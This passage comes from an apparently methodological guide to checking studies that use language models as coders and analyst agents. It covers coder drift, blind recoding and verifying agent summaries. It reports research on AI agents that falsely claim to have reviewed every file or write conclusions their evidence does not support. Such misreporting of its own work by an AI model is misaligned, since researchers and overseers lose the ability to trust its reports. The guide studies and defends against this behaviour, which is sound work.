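The failure also affected some prompts more than others. The study measured whether an answer contained at least one fabricated citation, so missing one changed an answer's result only if no other was detected. Among answers with citations, 26% were open to this error when the prompt asked for citations, compared with 15% when it asked only for a similarly long answer. The coder re-examined all 6,852 accepted citations in the answers open to this error and judged 1,836 of them fabricated.

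| | Before re-examination | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with citations that included a fabricated one | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Extra fabrication by post-trained models when asked for citations instead of length | 12.6 points | 28.4 points |

The direction of the result held, but its size more than doubled. The larger figure may not be more accurate. In the blind check, one in five of the coder's "fabricated" verdicts was wrong, so re-examining more citations from one prompt may also have added more false "fabricated" verdicts for that prompt. Naboulsi was the only person who labelled citations, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

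The coder's behaviour also changed during the run. It labelled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, though the mix of material had barely changed. Reading single verdicts would not have revealed this shift. Naboulsi found it by looking at the verdicts in the order the coder had produced them, then reran the coder on 500 of the same citations with the same prompts. About one verdict in six changed. There was no detectable difference between the study's prompts, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest one.

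Researchers should list every route by which a response can reach the final table and check a random sample from each, using data from the main study. In the invented study, some labels come from the coder's first output, others come from a retry after a failed quote check, and a program changes "neither" to "did not give in". Researchers should sample a route even if people skipped checking it because it looked safe in the pilot.

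### Claims in an agent's own summary

Researchers increasingly have an agent analyse the labels and draft the findings, but its summary may contain claims that no table supports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that research agents often write simplified conclusions that the evidence they cite doesn't support. If the summary says that model A apologises before giving in while model B argues first, but no code records whether a model argued, the researchers have to define that code and count how often it applies, or delete the sentence.

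An agent's account of its own work needs checking too. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files. They counted a file as read if the run's log showed that the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged what each report had claimed. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates may not hold for simpler work.

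Agents that made the false claims missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. If an analyst agent reports that it read all 500 marked replies in the invented study, the researchers should check that number against its log.

Even a summary with accurate figures can depend on an unchecked judgement. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that read other agents' transcripts and report patterns. One finding was that 94 of 112 failed attempts using Python on a set of expert-level questions (84%) ran without an error message but solved the wrong mathematical problem. In an audit of reports on two benchmarks, all 951 cited transcripts existed and every figure that a program could recompute was correct, but only 62% of the quotes on one benchmark and 41% on the other were verbatim.

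The program could confirm that 112 attempts failed, but not that 94 of them (84%) had the wrong mathematics, because a model made that judgment by reading them. Manglik and colleagues state this limit. Someone who wanted to rely on the 84% finding would have to read a random sample of the 94 and some of the other 18.

### Testing a claim by other means

Researchers can also test whether a claim holds when measured differently. The simplest tests are to repeat the coding with a model from another developer and to reword the rubric, since Baumann and colleagues found that the choice of model and prompt can create or reverse an effect.

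The second coder shouldn't see the first one's labels. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to spot answers that cited technical standards a newer document had replaced. The models saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. In some runs they also saw a record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

| Coder | Errors caught from the texts alone, out of 24 | Errors caught with the faulty record |
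|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Changing the record to read "no replacement recorded" didn't help. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but also brought back false alarms. An earlier coder's label may have less influence than an official record, but hiding it does no harm.

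String matching can test a claim without any coder. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, simple searches for phrases of empathy and self-reference gave rates that correlated with the coders' rates at 0.71 and 0.75. These correlations suggest that the coders didn't invent the pattern, but they don't rule out keyword-driven miscoding, because a coder that reacted to the same phrases would also agree with the search. It is more useful to search for something the coder should have relied on. In the invented study, a program can list the marked replies that name Canberra and never mention Sydney. Many of those marks will be false.

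New prompts can show whether a finding depends on the original ones. *Conduct Under Pressure* registered a replication on six new scenes, written after the codebook was frozen and the first results were seen. Six of the 17 manner codes had differed clearly between developers in the original three scenes, and four of those six did so again in the new ones. The paper kept only scenes on which a trial group of models split, so the replication is better evidence that these differences exist than of how large they are in ordinary use.

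If a claim depends on the coder's reading of particular replies, the most direct test is for a person to recode them blind, mixed with others. For the ten-point gap, the researchers could take 30 marked and 30 unmarked replies from each model, shuffle all 120 and have someone code them under the same blinding as the validation subsample. This would take about four hours. Suppose a checker who saw the labels had rejected only four of A's 30 marked replies, but the blind coder leaves nine of the same 30 unmarked. The first checker was probably accepting labels because they looked plausible, and the researchers should trust the blind coding.
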